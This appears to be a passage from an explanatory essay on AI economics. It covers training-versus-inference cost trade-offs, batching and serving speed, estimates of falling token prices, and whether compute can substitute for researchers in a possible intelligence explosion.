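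The formula also shows how much training is worth paying for. Suppose a company has to produce N answers, and c is 1. The running cost is then proportional to N/T, so

total cost = T + kN/T

for some constant k. The total is lowest when T equals √(kN), which makes spending on training equal to spending on running. If the best plan for a million answers is to spend $1 million on each, an answer costs $2. With 100 million answers, the best plan is to spend $10 million on each, and an answer costs 20 cents. A hundred times as many answers cut the price tenfold, because the company can afford a better-trained model.

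Developers often train a small model for longer than would be economical if few people were going to use it, or train it on a larger model's answers. Both methods raise the fixed cost and lower the cost of each use. A longer chain of thought or repeated attempts can instead replace some training, but they add to the cost of every question.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the exchange works only over a limited range, often a few powers of ten, and that prices may fall as output rises. Increasing returns must also eventually stop, because no amount of training will let a model write a word in less than one step of computation. It is reasonable to assume that twice as many copies produce twice the output when they answer customers' questions separately, but the assumption fails for a single hard proof, where a second copy may repeat what the first tried.

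### What speed costs

Reuse also lowers the cost of running a model, because many people can share one reading of its *parameters*, the numbers adjusted in training. As Erdil (2025) explains in *Inference economics of language models*, a chip has to read every parameter from its memory to produce one token. If requests from 100 people arrive together, the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all 100, which engineers call *batching*.

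A model with eight billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. At its top speed, Nvidia's H100 chip reads that much in about 4.8 thousandths of a second, so it can write about 206 tokens a second for one person. Erdil assumes that an H100 costs $2 an hour. One person using the chip alone would therefore pay about $2.70 per million tokens, while 300 people sharing it would each pay about a cent per million and get their answers just as fast. Beyond roughly 300 people, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so every answer slows down and the cost per token stops falling.

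These are ideal figures, and real savings are smaller. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment in which increasing simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6.

A company can make each answer faster by dividing the model among several chips, so that each chip reads only its own part. But the chips then have to combine their results several times in every layer of the network, and each exchange takes some millionths of a second even if they send very little data. With too many chips, these delays outweigh the time saved, so every model has a top speed on given hardware that buying more chips can't raise. The exchanges also take longer when the chips are serving more people. A very fast service must therefore handle fewer people's requests at once, which leaves fewer people to share the cost.

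The next table uses Erdil's figures for economical and maximum speeds. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes one user has all the chips in the fastest arrangement and each chip costs $2 an hour.

| Model | Economical speed, tokens a second | Cost per million tokens | Maximum speed, tokens a second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 189 | about $71 |
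| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 122 | about $219 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 215 | about $36 |

An answer at the maximum speed costs between 33 and 260 times as much and arrives at most twice as fast. Much of the extra cost is for the last small gain in speed, since sharing the chips with a second person would nearly halve the cost and hardly slow the answer. The chips and models are also no longer the newest, but the figures conflict with Hanson's expectation that buyers of fast emulated minds would pay almost nothing extra for serial speed over a wide range. Erdil gets a result close to Hanson's only when he assumes chips can exchange unlimited amounts of data at once. The top speed then costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest possible service.

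Customers seem willing to pay for speed. To match the services companies offered in 2024, Erdil had to assume that the value of a token rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so a token that arrives twice as fast is worth about eight times as much. He inferred this from how companies ran their models and did not ask customers.

A better method can also increase serial speed. In *speculative decoding*, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, replaces that token and lets the small model continue. The rule for rejecting tokens guarantees that any given text is as likely to be produced as if the large model had written it alone. By Erdil's calculations, this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at about the same cost per token. A new generation of Nvidia chips raised speed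 at a given cost by about 25 percent, so it would take about three such generations to match the gain from speculative decoding.

Batching lets conversations share the work of reading the model's parameters, but each conversation also has its own stored notes, which the model has to reread for every token it writes. Mistral Large 2's parameters take up 244 gigabytes, and its notes on a conversation of 100,000 tokens take up 36 gigabytes. With more than about seven such conversations at once, the chips spend more time reading notes than parameters. Reading these notes costs about $6 per million tokens, however many customers the company has. Long, individual thinking therefore benefits less from scale than short answers do.

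### Falling prices and rising bills

Companies have cut the price of AI answers quickly, but estimates of how quickly vary widely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The price per answer can fall by less, because newer models often write a long chain of thought before they answer. If the price per token falls tenfold but an answer takes five times as many tokens, the price of the answer only halves.

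Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated the cost of running a whole test, counting every token. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and about 12 a year on competition mathematics. It also fell by a factor of about 5 on software repairs, but that estimate is based on so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall.

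They split the gain on the science questions by cause. Hardware became about 1.4 times cheaper a year, and competition between companies contributed another factor of about 1.15. They attribute the remaining factor of 3.2, about 70 percent of the doublings, to better algorithms in a broad sense. That category includes training small models on the answers of large ones, so part of the gain comes from developers who paid a higher fixed cost to make each use cheaper.

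Over the same period, using the best model available became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both can happen. If the same amount of thinking becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as much thinking, getting the best score costs ten times as much as before. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of the test constant.

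Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that prices fell much more slowly. He combined the results of many tests into one scale of ability and measured how posted prices changed for models of equal ability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. Half of that fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered his data. He found no fall from January to July 2026.

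| Estimate | What stays the same | Period | Change in price a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on a test | April 2024–November 2025 | 5 to 10 times lower |
| Epoch AI | Performance on a task | since 2023 | about 13 times lower |
| Zhu, per token | Ability, averaged over the market | January 2025–July 2026 | 40% lower |
| Zhu, per token | The model itself | January 2025–July 2026 | 7% lower |
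| Gundlach and colleagues | Being the best model available | April 2024–November 2025 | 3 to 18 times higher |

The studies' estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, and Gundlach's team mainly uses models that offered the best score for their price. Both describe what a careful buyer could pay. Zhu averages over the whole market, including expensive models that few people may need. His result also depends on which tests he includes. When he left out six tests whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the fall in price shrank to about 30 percent a year.

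Zhu cannot tell whether the price of a completed task, which matters most to a buyer, rose or fell. He withdrew a result that an earlier version of his paper had reported. He had each model's token counts only from the summer of 2026 and had to assume they had always been the same. His task data cover just 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, so they don't contradict that estimate.

In Zhu's figures, the price of using the same model hardly changed, and the gain came from new models that did more for a similar price. This is weak evidence that new methods matter more than faster machines, because companies may keep a posted price the same while their own costs fall, and the new models may also have taken more compute to train.

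Fast-falling prices make expensive methods harder to justify. The company in the earlier example could spend $1 million to cut the cost of an answer from $1 to one cent. If it answers a million questions a year and prices hold steady, it recovers the money in about a year. But if both the old and new methods become ten times cheaper every year, the saving per answer shrinks just as fast, and total savings never exceed about $430,000. The company would need about 2.3 million questions a year to break even. With fewer, it would do better to wait for someone else's cheaper model, unless lower prices bring it many more questions.

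### Whether compute can replace researchers

A large budget can pay for researchers or for the compute they use in experiments. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, researchers who think faster will soon have to wait for compute, as Amdahl's law would suggest. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far compute and researchers can replace each other.

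They use a standard economic formula in which K is research compute, L is thinking by researchers and γ is the weight on compute:

research effort = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily compute and thinking can replace each other. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, companies increase their compute per researcher by about σ percent. The next table gives both inputs equal weight, keeps compute fixed and increases thinking a thousandfold.

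| σ | Research effort increases |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 330 times |
| 1 | about 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | not at all |

At σ = 0.5, the formula gives the same result as Amdahl's rule for a project that spends half its time waiting. The value of a thousandfold increase in thinking therefore depends almost entirely on σ.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and compute in various years between 2014 and 2024. One version of their model gave 2.58, which would make thinking a very good replacement for compute. Another gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that thinking can't replace compute at all.

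The estimates differ because one version measures compute in calculating steps and the other in experiments near the size of the largest current models. Over the decade, steps became much cheaper while wages rose, and companies bought far more steps per researcher, as they would if steps could replace researchers. But if steps become ten times cheaper and a full-size experiment needs a thousand times as many, each experiment costs a hundred times more. The price of experiments rose faster than researchers' wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers could not do without them.

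The lower estimate is especially fragile. Whitfill and Wu had only one report, from 2024, of how OpenAI divided its compute between research and training. They assumed that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training every year. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, so an estimate near zero may reflect it more than what the companies did. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong. The higher estimate uses better data but ignores the growth of experiments. Both estimates come from just 27 observations.

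Researchers might avoid the problem by learning more from small experiments. If they can predict the result of a full-size experiment from one a thousandth the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. Better thinking would then replace compute by improving how they experiment. But small experiments could miss innovations such as the Transformer, whose gains grow with scale.

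Whitfill and Wu conclude that AI systems that do research could improve themselves explosively on a fixed stock of chips if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require each improvement to make the next one easier to find, and human researchers could then have caused the explosion without AI. They consider this fairly implausible.

Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and others later listed more possible shortages in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. AI systems might help with only some parts of research, so that the parts left to people slow down the rest. There might also be too little compute for experiments, for running the AI researchers or for training their successors. Faster thinking would at most ease the shortage of human labour, and it would increase competition for compute.

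Ingenuity has sometimes replaced a great deal of money. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a projection for one earlier AI model in which a billion-dollar version would pass about 80 percent of a test and a trillion-dollar version 90 percent. People had already beaten both figures by using existing models more inventively. The projection may have been poor, but it shows how easily a forecast can go wrong when it assumes methods won't change.

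### New tasks and cheaper old ones

When the price of an answer drops from $1 to one cent, people start attempting tasks worth between one cent and $1 to them. Anyone who already paid $1 saves 99 cents and may otherwise carry on as before. The effect of cheaper thinking therefore depends on how many tasks have a value between the two prices, and nobody can tell that from the tasks people attempt today.

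Suppose a company has an archive of old contracts, and checking one for mistakes is worth five cents on average. At $1 a contract, no company would do it. With the $1 million method, each check costs one cent, for a net gain of four cents, so the company needs more than 25 million contracts to make a profit. It would lose $600,000 by checking 10 million contracts and gain $3 million by checking 100 million. The break-even point is about 25 times higher than for the customers' questions because the company would never have paid $1 for a check, so its gain is the cost subtracted from five cents, not from $1.

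People seem to be finding many new uses for cheap thinking. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, includes a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. The growth in demand could also come from longer chains of thought on old tasks, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the work is new.

Cheaper thinking changes little when something else limits the work. If a drug trial costs $50 million and the thinking behind it $1 million, free thinking would lower the total by about 2 percent, and hardly any more trials would go ahead. Free thinking could matter much more if it helped people choose better drugs to test. A lower price also doesn't help with a task the model cannot do however long it thinks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that more reinforcement learning has let models do tasks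 that no amount of extra thinking had made possible. For those tasks, someone has to pay for the training first.

People with ordinary tasks can help pay for a model that solves a difficult one. Very few people needed a proof of Erdős and Sós's conjecture, and nobody would have trained a model like Astra just to find one. But OpenAI can spread the cost of training over everyone who uses the model for letters, programs and homework. Once the model was trained, using it to settle the conjecture, which had been open for 64 years, cost only another $363.
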